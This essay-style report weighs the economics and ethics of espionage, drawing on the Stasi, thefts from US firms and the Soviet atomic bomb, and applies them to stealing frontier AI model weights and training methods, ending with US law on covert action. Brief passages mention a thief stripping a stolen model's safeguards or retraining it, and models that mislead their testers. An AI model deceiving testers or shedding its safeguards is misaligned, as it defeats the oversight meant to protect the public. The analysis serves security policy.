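The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants in the West sent home. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared the flow of this information from 1970 to 1989 with total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War.

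The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports that spying kept East German productivity about 15 per cent higher, relative to West Germany's, than it would otherwise have been. The association puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year and says the study drew on 151,627 items of information about 16 industries.

An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), explains the method in detail. For each industry, they counted the items that arrived over three years, relative to the industry's output, and checked whether its productivity gap with West Germany narrowed over the next three. They allowed for the initial gap and for the number of patent applications on each side, a rough measure of ordinary research.

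The Stasi might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make the spying look more useful than it was. To guard against this, Glitz and Meyersson looked at information from informants already in place in 1970, whose recruitment could not have been influenced by later priorities. They also looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, which they think was often because the informants had retired or lost their jobs. Both approaches gave somewhat larger effects than the main estimate. The stolen information also did not predict how West German productivity changed relative to that of 18 other developed countries, which is what one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

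From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received, and rated only 2.8 per cent of the graded items "very valuable". These few items had by far the largest effect on productivity. Items with middling grades, which made up most of the material, had no detectable effect. Items with low grades seemed to help a little, so either the Stasi's evaluators sometimes misjudged items or the estimates are imprecise.

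The gains were largest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level, presumably because its engineers could make better use of what they received. The Stasi's main target was electronics, where East Germany was far behind. By the 2017 estimates, West German productivity in electronics was 376 per cent higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416 per cent higher in 1989. The spying slowed the growth of this gap, which would otherwise have reached an estimated 562 per cent.

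Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. In the 2017 version, industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information was associated with about 0.16 fewer applications per million euros of output, about half the East German average of 0.31. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, but that is a large drop. OODA Loop quotes Meyersson as calling espionage "a way to keep up" and saying it was not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

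A later study, *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Hünermund and Hipp, 2024), complicates this a little. It followed more than 25,000 East German inventors after reunification, when most of their employers closed or changed hands. Inventors in fields that had benefited from espionage were more likely to find new employers and keep inventing. They may have learned from the stolen material even while it reduced the number of new inventions around them. But the study covers only people who were still patenting in 1989 and 1990, so it leaves out those who never became inventors because the Stasi had already supplied the technology.

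East Germany's spying was cheap. The last head of its foreign intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that the service's yearly operating budget in the late 1980s was about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. Even if he left out much of the spending, the benefits were worth many times the amount he reported.

The East German case can't show how much the victims lost. Glitz and Meyersson found no effect on West German productivity or patenting, and they had expected none, because companies in the two countries mostly sold in separate markets. They point out that theft between competitors in one market could well lower the victim's productivity. American and Chinese AI companies do compete for some of the same customers, so assessing the victims' losses requires a different kind of evidence.

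### What happened to American firms

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, a draft paper by Kao and Tadepalli (2026), uses court records, government announcements and reports from security firms to identify 164 publicly known attempts to steal secrets from companies in the United States, of which 126 succeeded. China was the beneficiary in about four out of five cases, and semiconductor companies were the most frequent target.

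One study compared companies that had lost secrets with others in the same industry. Within five years of the start of the spying, the victims' revenue was about 40 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Their spending on research and development eventually fell by a similar amount, though more gradually and less consistently.

Spies tend to target industry leaders, whose revenue might have fallen even without a theft. The 38 failed attempts help to rule out this explanation, because those companies had also attracted spies but their revenue did not fall. The comparison isn't perfect, since a company with poor security may be badly run in other ways, but Kao and Tadepalli found no measurable difference between the two groups before the spying began. They have too few cases to say with confidence that successful thefts reduced research spending more than failed ones did.

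A loss of 40 per cent is very large compared with the two-company example, in which a one-sided theft cuts the victim's revenue by only 19 per cent. One reason may be that the cases that reach a court or a newspaper are the serious ones. Kao and Tadepalli stress that many thefts remain secret and may be quite different, so their figure doesn't describe the average theft. Almost all the losses came from cases in which the victim had claimed high damages, which suggests that most of the harm came from a few crucial secrets, much as most of East Germany's gain did.

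Kao and Tadepalli also found that ten years after the first theft in an industry, American exports in it were about 40 per cent lower and world exports about 10 per cent lower. Chinese exports did not rise to make up the difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict Whitney and Gaisford's view that spreading a technology ought to increase what the world produces, because exports can fall without any fall in production. If a Chinese factory uses a stolen design to make parts it used to import, trade shrinks but the parts still get made. Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge that their figures miss gains of this kind. They also didn't measure what buyers paid, so their evidence largely leaves out the consumers who gain in the theory.

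The victim companies hardly changed their behaviour afterwards. They kept filing patents with inventors in China, hiring Chinese science graduates of American universities and selling in the Chinese market. But the number of Asian scientists they employed fell by 50 per cent over five years, while the number of other scientists fell by 30 per cent. Kao and Tadepalli think this is because Asian scientists had better offers elsewhere, since employees' reviews did not rate the companies as less inclusive than before. That is plausible, but they admit that reviews might miss a manager who quietly stops making offers to Chinese applicants.

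### Why similar economies spy on each other

William Akoto, a political scientist, compared how complex countries' products are with how often they take part in economic espionage over computer networks. According to American University's *William Akoto, Who spies on whom?*, he found that such spying was less likely between two countries the more their products differed in complexity. This is not the pattern one might expect, in which backward countries do most of the stealing and advanced ones do most of the losing.

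Akoto argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Secret Cyber Wars* that states steal from those whose secrets they can use. A design for solar panels, for example, is of little use to a country without the factories and skilled workers to make them. He concludes that the United States should expect economic espionage from France, Germany and Britain as well as from China and Russia. The East German results fit this well, because the stolen information helped most where the thief was already nearly as good as the victim.

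His finding rests on operations that someone detected and traced to a country, and these may over-represent certain pairs of countries. It also describes how states behave, and states may misjudge what they gain. Still, it is relevant to whether mutual spying can benefit both sides, because rivals have to be similar enough to use each other's secrets and different enough to have some worth taking. Two leading AI companies that read the same papers and hire from the same universities may meet the first condition better than the second.

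### How far this applies to AI

None of these studies examines frontier AI companies separately, so applying their findings to AI requires judgement. Some of the American evidence is mildly encouraging for the laboratories. Revenue fell most in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a single technology can last for years, and research spending fell only in industries with many competitors. Frontier AI has few competitors and spends enormous sums on research, and its methods quickly become outdated. A laboratory may therefore have replaced a stolen method before the thief has finished putting it to use. This would be less likely if the stolen secret gave the thief the whole finished product.

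AI companies also depend on many of the same people and firms, which spreads both the gains and the losses. An investor with equal stakes in both exporters would do better even if only one of them stole, since their joint profit would rise from 800 to 965. But that gain would last only as long as both kept paying for research. AI investors sometimes back competitors. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, though their models compete.

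A chip maker can lose from mutual theft that leaves both of its customers better off. If the stolen methods let the exporters use fewer chips, and chips made up their entire unit cost, their spending on chips would fall from 1,600 to 1,426 even though output rose. If the methods saved something else, such as engineers' time, the chip maker would sell more. Bellaby rightly warns that the harm of theft spreads to people who have done nothing wrong, but benefits can spread the same way, and which is larger depends on what the thief took.

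Ideas spread without theft when engineers move between laboratories, researchers publish papers, and developers release their weights, as several in China do. The faster ideas spread this way, the less difference theft makes. In the example, immediate theft costs a sole inventor 129 in profit. If the rival would have worked out the method within six months anyway, theft costs the inventor only half as much in the first year and nothing after that, and the thief's advantage is just as brief. Theft makes the most difference where lawful channels are closed, as they were for East Germany under the Western trade embargo and partly are between the United States and China.

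Spying can also close those channels. The firms that Kao and Tadepalli studied mostly stayed open, perhaps because they had already taken the risk into account. AI laboratories may react more strongly, since some have hired former intelligence officers and begun to monitor their staff. If fear of spies leads a laboratory to stop publishing, its rivals lose a steady supply of free ideas and get only the occasional stolen one. Universities and small companies lose the free ideas too, and they have no intelligence service to steal for them.

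The most serious difference is that the economic models treat the spread of technology as a benefit. That is reasonable for cheaper microchips. In frontier AI, the ability that spreads might help people write software or attack it, and often a single model does both. Mutual theft in the two-company example is worth 516 in total to the companies and their buyers. If it also made a disaster costing 100,000 more likely by just over half a percentage point, it would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate the real numbers with any confidence, but the calculation would have to include them. A theft that narrows the leader's advantage may also give both laboratories a reason to spend less time on safety, as in the race models.

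Some people would reply that it is more dangerous for only one company or government to have such abilities. A rival with a similar model could at least defend itself, and the leader would have less power over everyone else. This is a serious argument if the leader is likely to abuse its position. But it supports spreading defensive abilities more clearly than it supports stealing whatever abilities a rival has, because the government that steals them may be just as likely to abuse them.

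The case for spreading technology is strongest for methods that make AI systems safer. If a company discovers how to stop a model from deceiving its testers, it benefits when rivals use the method too, because an accident at a rival company could hurt it. It therefore has good reason to publish the method or share it directly with competitors, so a foreign intelligence service that stole it would be taking something the company might have given away.

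### Whether a gain to the world gives a right to take

Even if a theft left the world richer, the thief would not necessarily be entitled to carry it out. When A alone steals, it gains 276 and B loses 111, so A could have offered B a licence fee of 200 and both would have been better off. A covert thief pays nothing and, as Bellaby observes, the victim bears the cost of development while the recipient gets the innovation free. Gains large enough to compensate the losers do little for them if nobody intends to pay the compensation.

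The owner may refuse to sell, or its government may forbid the sale. East Germany could say that the embargo had left it no lawful way to obtain many Western technologies, and a Chinese company could say something similar about American export controls. This is a reasonable complaint about the controls if their purpose is to keep another country poor, but it is a much weaker defence of theft if the owner has withheld the technology because it could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The thief then imposes a risk on third parties as well as a loss on the owner, without the consent of either.

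A government that steals from its rivals can hardly object when they steal from it. But a company still has grounds to object when a foreign service takes its secrets in return for something its own government stole, because its managers and employees did not agree to the exchange. They may also have paid for research they would never have begun had they known about it. Governments could instead agree openly to share research, with the companies' consent. That would spread the same knowledge and leave someone willing to pay for further research.

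George Washington and Alexander Hamilton endorsed a programme to obtain the secrets of the British textile industry, as Kao and Tadepalli recount, and the young United States grew rich partly on European inventions it took without permission. Many people in later generations benefited, including people in other countries. American officials should therefore be modest when they condemn others, and a poorer country today can reasonably ask why it should be the first to refrain. The British manufacturers may still have had grounds for complaint, though, and a poorer country that wants to use AI now can often run freely released models, an alternative that textile makers in the 1790s did not have.

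A government that urgently needed a rival's AI to stop an epidemic would have a far better claim to it than one that wanted to help its software companies. Under world trade rules, a government may override the patent on a medicine to protect public health, but it has to act openly and pay the owner adequately, and a court or other authority can review the payment. Even in an epidemic, a government that wants a rival's AI should ask for access first, take no more than it needs and pay for it afterwards. A covert theft meets none of those conditions unless the government eventually admits to it.

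## What copying a model's weights does

Once a foreign intelligence service has copied a model's weights, its government has the same working model as the company that trained it. A government that steals only a training method still has to build a model with it.

A government that copies the weights of a model that can find flaws in software gains that ability, so two organisations have it instead of one. Learning a fact about a rival, such as its latest test scores, can change what ministers decide but gives them no new abilities. RAND (2024), a study of how companies could protect their weights, describes them as the product of all the computing power, data and better methods that go into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Today's most powerful models require billions of dollars of investment,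 according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), and a thief avoids most of that.

### What the taker can do and what it lacks

According to RAND, someone who copies a model's weights needs chips to run it and knowledge of its architecture, or how its parts are arranged, but specialists might infer the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so anyone with the weights and some suitable chips could start using the model almost immediately.

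Running thousands of copies is much harder. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If both countries devoted the same share of their chips to the same model, the United States could run about 16 copies for every Chinese one. A stolen model would help China most with tasks that need only a few copies, such as searching one program for flaws, and least with projects that need large teams of AI agents.

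A state that copies a model's weights also lacks the people who made the model. Nobody can read the weights as instructions for building it, and they don't show which experiments failed or what the researchers plan to try next. The state can adapt the model with further training, but it can't get the next model from its weights.

That limit may be weakening. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors. A stolen model that is good at AI research could make up for some of the thief's lack of skill. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) had already recommended that developers secure their critical software against theft if AI becomes able to improve itself rapidly to a catastrophic level.

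### How fast a copy ages

China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. If a Chinese laboratory copied a leading American model on the day it was finished, it would catch up that day. But if both countries kept improving at the same pace as before, the laboratory's own models would have matched the copy six and a half months later anyway, and the Americans would have the same lead again.

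A copy that speeds up research has a more lasting effect. If it lets the Chinese laboratory work a quarter faster, the laboratory's own models match the copy after 5.2 months, which leaves the laboratory 5.2 months behind instead of 6.5. If the copy doubles the laboratory's speed, the gap falls to about 3.3 months. These figures assume that the extra speed ends once the laboratory's own models match the copy. A thief with continuing access could take each new model as it appeared and never fall far behind.

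A smaller lead leaves the leader less time for caution. Anthropic recently postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A lead of six and a half months would cover four six-week delays, and one of 5.2 months would cover three, but the leader has no lead while a stolen copy is new.

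In the race models discussed earlier, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, but only if it knows the lead has shrunk. A company that hasn't noticed the theft may keep testing its model for months while a foreign army is already using a copy.

### No safeguards and no recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic said that between December 2025 and August 2026 it shut down operations involving cyberattacks, state surveillance, weapons software and biological research. It couldn't have done so if those users had run the model on their own machines. ProtoThema notes that a thief can run a stolen model without the safeguards its developer applies to the commercial version. Training also makes the model itself more cautious, but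 a thief could retrain it to behave differently.

Developers can also correct or withdraw a model if they find it misleads testers. A stolen copy keeps the fault, and the developer can't warn users it doesn't know about. In a proposed framework for AI law, Anthropic (2026) classes the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident.

A stolen copy of a model's weights can itself be copied. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The real probability of a leak is unknown, but if each holder of a dangerous model had a 5 per cent chance of losing it in a given year, a second holder would raise the chance of a leak to almost 10 per cent. A state that steals a model has good reason to guard it, but may share it with contractors,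 military units and allies.

The harm from copying a model's weights depends on what the model can do. Anthropic calls models with published weights a public good if they have no dangerous capabilities, because users pay only for the computing power. Stealing a harmless model wrongs its owner but hardly endangers anyone else.

### Weights compared with methods and distilled abilities

| | Weights | Training methods | Distilled abilities |
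|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker must still do | Run the model | Train a model of its own | Train a model on the answers |
| How much of the original's ability it gets | All of it | As much as its chips, data and staff allow | Part of it |
| Help with later models | Indirect, if the model is good at research | Direct, often for several generations | Limited |
| What the owner can do about it | Very little once the copy exists | Very little once a rival knows | Close accounts and restrict answers |

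Methods are harder to guard than weights. RAND points out that few people need to read all of a model's weights, whereas many researchers and engineers need to know its architecture. Methods can also be worth more to a country that is short of chips, because a method that halves the computing power needed for training has much the same effect as doubling the chips available for it. Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into highly restricted computing clusters to protect such secrets.

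Distillation, the subject of September's American advisory, gives the taker less than either, and the developer can shut out a customer it suspects.

Stealing weights is the quickest way to spread a dangerous ability, because the thief doesn't have to develop a working model first, but stealing methods may do more to erode a leader's advantage over several years.

### The Soviet copy of the American bomb

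The Soviet Union stole the design of the atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it. The historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate that the Soviets obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's workers were Soviet spies.

Two of the most important Soviet spies were physicists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis and began passing secrets there before the British sent him to America. Ted Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18, and was 19 when he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. Both gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs confessed in 1950, but Hall didn't, and the American government did not prosecute him because it did not want to reveal that it had decoded Soviet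 messages.

The second source mattered because Soviet leaders feared being deceived. In October 1941 they had received a British report that a bomb was feasible, but did not act on it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says this was because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected disinformation. Two separate accounts of the plutonium design were easier to trust than one. A government that steals an AI model can test it within hours, though it may still worry about hidden flaws.

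Secrecy also slowed the Soviet scientists down. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Igor Kurchatov, who led them, couldn't tell most of his colleagues about the spying, so he presented stolen findings as his own suggestions and left them to do the research independently. They came to admire his intuition. The physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote in The New York Review of Books that Kurchatov also decided to follow the Manhattan Project's route and pursue both plutonium and uranium-235.

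A bomb design was useless without nuclear material. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium, Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Kurchatov thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them prospecting for or mining uranium. Engineers had to close the first plutonium reactor for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, but the Soviet Union didn't test one until 29 August 1949, and it was closely based on the American design.

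In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Holloway estimated that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which implies that spying saved them two or three years. They had excellent physicists, two of whom had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spying saved any time, because the Soviets put so much effort into checking what they stole, though he thinks it certainly reduced their uncertainty. Holloway's estimate is an informed guess, but it seems more plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

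Copying a model's weights would save a state more of the work than copying the bomb design saved the Soviets. The Soviets had plans for a weapon in 1945 and took four years to build one, whereas a state that copies weights has the equivalent of the weapon itself. The model also reflects much of its makers' unwritten skill, such as good choices of data that they may not be able to explain. But the state doesn't acquire that skill and would lack it when training a successor. Chips limit the state as uranium limited the Soviets, but mostly by restricting how many copies of the model it can run.

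### The argument from balance

Hall believed he was making the world safer. According to KGB records, he considered the Soviet Union the only country that could be trusted with the bomb. Since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, he wanted the Soviets to keep up with the work so that no one could blackmail them at the peace conference. More than 50 years later, he suggested that his spying might have prevented an atomic war, perhaps an American attack on China, though he admitted this was hypothetical.

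His trust in Stalin was badly misplaced, but his reasoning doesn't depend on it. If only one country has a decisive weapon, it can threaten everybody else. If a second country gets the weapon, each can deter the other, so a theft that ends the monopoly may protect millions of people, including people in the country that lost its secret.

Holloway's estimate weakens Hall's defence. If the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 anyway, spying could have prevented wars only in the two or three years before that. It is also partly to blame for what the bomb encouraged in the same period. Stalin had earlier refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev argue that he agreed in 1950 partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans. They intervened anyway, and the war killed millions. Stalin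 had other reasons for changing his mind, so no one can say how much difference the theft made.

Chinese officials could make a similar argument about AI. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei called for slower development, the state-run Global Times accused him of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Some Americans fear Chinese dominance, and Arnold (2025) warns in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that China could gain a strategic monopoly on global power if it developed human-level AI first, perhaps with the help of espionage.

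Stealing a model is a poor way to restore a balance, however. A small nuclear arsenal can deter a much larger one because even a few bombs can destroy cities, and a bomb built in 1949 was still frightening in 1955. Two countries with the same AI model are far from equal if one can run 16 times as many copies, and the weaker side would have to keep stealing newer models because its copy would soon be out of date. A copy would help the weaker side find and repair flaws in its own software that the model could exploit, but the model's owner could provide much of this benefit by sharing the flaws it finds.

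### The argument from the lead

People who want to protect a leader's advantage say the leader can use the extra time to make its technology safe. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for extending the American lead over China to gain time to manage risks and a stronger position in international negotiations. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend) could greatly reduce the danger if it came before models reach critical levels of ability. Stealing a model's weights takes away that time. It also lets a second organisation decide how carefully to run the model, so the first organisation's care is no longer enough to prevent an accident.

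The argument works only if the leader uses its lead for caution. Anthropic's delay is evidence that one company will do so for at least six weeks. But Alberto recounts that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company also speeds up the rest of the field. A government that uses its whole lead to go faster can't complain that the theft of a model reduced its time for safety, though it can still complain that the thief has spread a dangerous model.

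Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If it wouldn't, a monopoly on the best model is less frightening than Hall's argument assumes, and losing it is less disastrous for the leader. Bauschard also asks why anyone should expect the United States to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to outweigh those factors. If the United States might lose control, a second copy would add another chance of losing control without offsetting the first.

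The choice between the two arguments therefore depends on whether the leader or the technology poses the greater danger. People who expect the leader to abuse its power have a reason to want a rival to catch up, while those who mainly fear accidents or misuse have a reason to want as few copies as possible. At present, a stolen copy would do little to limit the leader's power, because the leader has more computing power, but it would immediately expose everyone to the risks of a second copy. This makes the argument from the lead stronger, even though leaders have often given the public little reason to trust their caution.

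If AI soon sped up research so much that a six-month lead became permanent, the argument from balance would be harder to dismiss. A government that expected to remain at a rival's mercy might reasonably accept more risk. It would still do better to seek a binding agreement first, because a secret copy of the leader's weights would give the leader no reason to restrain itself until the government revealed it.

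### How well the laboratories guard their weights

A lead in AI protects nobody if rivals can copy the leader's model. RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for model weights, ranging from level 1, which stops only amateurs, to level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states. Companies don't have to follow them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) describes level 3 as protection against organised cybercrime and disloyal insiders. It lists 262 security controls and estimates that a company could introduce them within six to 12 months.

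On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the report cited two people familiar with security assessments of the companies, and that Reuters could not independently confirm it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were well below the level needed to keep out a state like China. ynet's Israeli account of the story, *חשש בארה"ב*, notes that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

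Anthropic had already admitted in its August risk report that its security was not good enough to stop the most sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers, and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company has since fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, Mathur reports. Better protection would slow research, because companies would have to isolate systems and let fewer employees see sensitive work. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories should be "required to do a lot more".

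She has a good case. A company that trains a model it can't protect puts other people at risk as well as its own property, and it may have to accept slower progress to keep them safe. Its weak security undermines any claim that the world is safer because a careful company is ahead, though it doesn't excuse theft.

### A copy taken only for study

Suppose a government has good evidence that a foreign company's unreleased model can help people make biological weapons, and that the company is hiding it. The government's scientists want the weights to test the model themselves. They could learn more from the model than from stolen test results, particularly if the company had run the wrong tests. They could also prepare defences before the model is released.

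This purpose is much better than commercial gain, but the copy is the same one a thief would take for profit. Once the scientists have it, the country's army and AI companies will want it too, and the rival cannot check that they never get it. Test results pose a much smaller risk because they can show that a danger exists without enabling anyone to cause it.

A government should therefore try everything else before copying a model's weights. It can test a model that is already on sale by paying to use it. If the model is unreleased, it can ask the company to admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to do, or it can share its own evidence with the company's government. Stealing test results would usually come next. Copying the weights would be defensible only if these measures failed and the danger was grave and imminent.

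The government would also have to guard the copy better than the company guards the original. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes level 5 sites for running trained models, with limited outside connections and tightly restricted physical access, and says they could be built now with proven technology. Such sites are too restrictive for most commercial work but would suit a small team studying one dangerous model. A government should have one ready before it takes the copy. It should also decide beforehand who may use the model and when they must destroy it, because afterwards too many people will have reasons to keep it.

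## The legal line between clandestine collection and covert action

A government's plans for a stolen model can also determine who has to approve the theft. In the United States, an agency that secretly copies a model to learn about it needs much less permission than one that secretly uses the copy to change something abroad. The copying is clandestine collection, meaning intelligence gathering that the agency hopes its target will never notice. The later use may be covert action. The United States has published more detailed rules on this difference than most countries have, but Congress wrote most of those rules with coups and arms shipments in mind.

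When President Eisenhower had the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) organise the overthrow of Iran's elected government in 1953, no law required him to tell Congress. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) traces the change in the law to the 1970s, when newspapers exposed CIA programmes in Southeast Asia and spying on anti-war activists at home. In 1974 Congress barred the CIA from spending money on covert action abroad unless the president found it important to national security. In the 1980s the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua without telling Congress. Congress wrote the present rule in 1991.

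### The definition and its exceptions

That rule is section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. Covert action is government activity to influence "political, economic, or military conditions abroad" when the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Congress then made four groups of exceptions:

- activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, along with traditional counterintelligence, measures to keep government programmes secure, and administration
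- traditional diplomatic or military activities, and routine support for them
- traditional law enforcement by American law enforcement agencies, and routine support for it
- routine support for the open activities of other American agencies abroad

The first exception used to be narrower. Under the 1974 law, an operation was exempt only if its sole purpose was to obtain intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee said in its 1991 report that neither the CIA nor Congress had applied so strict a test in practice. Working with a foreign intelligence service, for example, produces information but also has other results. The committee added that it did not want "primary purpose" to become a way to design operations that avoid the requirements.

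According to the committee, "traditional" means customary, so a new technique can qualify without an exact precedent. But officials can't make an operation traditional just by calling it that. The committee cited the arms sales to Iran as an example of going well beyond diplomacy.

The exception for counterintelligence also has a limit. Suppose the FBI discovers a spy in an American AI laboratory and feeds him false research. The *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference* (1991) accepts that such deception may substantially affect a foreign power's military plans, but says it would become covert action if its purpose were to bring about major changes in that power's defence policy. By that reasoning, the FBI may mislead the spy to protect the laboratory, but it would probably need the president's approval to misdirect a rival's whole AI programme.

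### What follows from the label

Before authorising a covert action, the president must determine that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The president records this decision in a written document called a finding, which in an emergency can follow the decision by up to 48 hours. The finding must name every agency that will play a significant part and state whether outsiders will help. It can't approve something that has already happened, or authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any American statute. No agency may spend money on the operation until the president has issued a finding.

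The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to eight people: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member of each party on the two committees. After 180 days, the president must either show the finding to all members of both committees or explain again why they can't see it.

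A president who gives the committees no advance notice at all must inform them "in a timely fashion". In 1986, the Justice Department argued in a memorandum that this phrase gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell them. Both committees strongly disagreed. The first President Bush later promised to give notice within a few days, but said the Constitution might allow him to wait longer. Congress adopted his "few days" as the meaning of the statute and acknowledged that it couldn't settle the constitutional question.

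The committees can't veto a covert action, though Congress can refuse to pay for one. According to the Senate committee, the committees' advice has to take the place of the public debate that normally precedes a major foreign policy decision.

Clandestine collection does not require a presidential finding. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant activities they expect to undertake. The agency decides what is significant. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that the agency should then generally notify the committees within 14 days. The criteria for significance include a serious risk to life, a major effect on foreign policy and the use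 of a collection technique very different from earlier ones. An operation to copy a leading Chinese model would almost certainly qualify, but it would not need the president's signature. By custom, agencies sometimes brief only the committees' four leading members on their most sensitive collection.

### Hiding the act and hiding the sponsor

Intelligence officers often call an operation "clandestine" if it hides the act and "covert" if it hides the sponsor. Copying a file without leaving a trace is clandestine, while a public newspaper campaign that a government secretly pays for is covert. An operation can be both, as when an agency corrupts a company's training run and makes the damage look like a hardware fault.

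The legal term is narrower than the everyday one, because covert action must aim to influence conditions abroad as well as be secret. The Senate committee wrote that an operation is not covert action if the government keeps it secret beforehand but intends to acknowledge it once it takes place. Because the test is what the government intended at the time, a later announcement may reveal little about whether an operation qualified. President Obama announced the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden on the night it happened, yet DeVine lists it as a covert action, and a former deputy director of the CIA has described it as one that ran through a military chain of command.

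### The dispute over military authority

Title 10 of the US Code governs the armed forces, while Title 50 contains most of the law on intelligence. The armed services committees oversee Title 10 operations and the intelligence committees oversee Title 50 operations, so an operation's label also determines which members of Congress learn about it.

In 1991 the negotiators gave a fairly strict account of traditional military activities. The operation had to be under a military commander, and American forces had to be fighting already or have approval to plan for a fight. The government also had to intend to acknowledge its role in the operation as a whole. The Senate committee added that secretly recruiting or influencing foreigners to help with a possible future operation went beyond routine support and so required a finding.

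The Pentagon classifies much of this work as "operational preparation of the environment", which it treats as a traditional military activity. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee complained that overuse of the term had made the distinction "all but meaningless", because the Pentagon applied it wherever an operation might theoretically take place in the distant future. The committee repeated the complaint in 2016. Some lawyers reply that Titles 10 and 50 support each other and that nobody should expect a clean division. Their view is realistic, because the Secretary of Defense has authority under both, but it doesn't settle which committee an official should notify.

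Computer networks made the dispute harder to avoid. An intruder who can read a company's files can often delete them too. The National Security Agency, which gathers intelligence, has also long shared a chief with the military's Cyber Command. Before 2018, officials disagreed about whether secret military operations in foreign networks needed a finding. Negotiators on that year's defence bill, quoted by DeVine, said this disagreement had limited the Pentagon, outside war zones, to proposing operations it could carry out openly from traceable computers.

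Congress settled the matter largely in the Pentagon's favour. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, clandestine military operations in cyberspace and "associated preparatory actions" now count as traditional military activities. The president or the Secretary of Defense must authorise the operation, and it must serve one of several purposes, such as carrying out an approved military plan or defending against cyberattacks. One listed purpose could cover many kinds of operations, because it includes those "directed by the President or the Secretary".

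The 2018 law no longer requires the government to expect hostilities or to acknowledge the wider operation. It describes secrecy in almost the same words as the definition of covert action. The CIA and Cyber Command could therefore use the same code against the same foreign laboratory under different rules. If the aim were to damage the laboratory's work, the CIA would need a presidential finding, but Cyber Command might not.

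| | Covert action | Intelligence collection | Clandestine military cyber operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | The president, in a finding | Usually the agency | The president or the Secretary of Defense |
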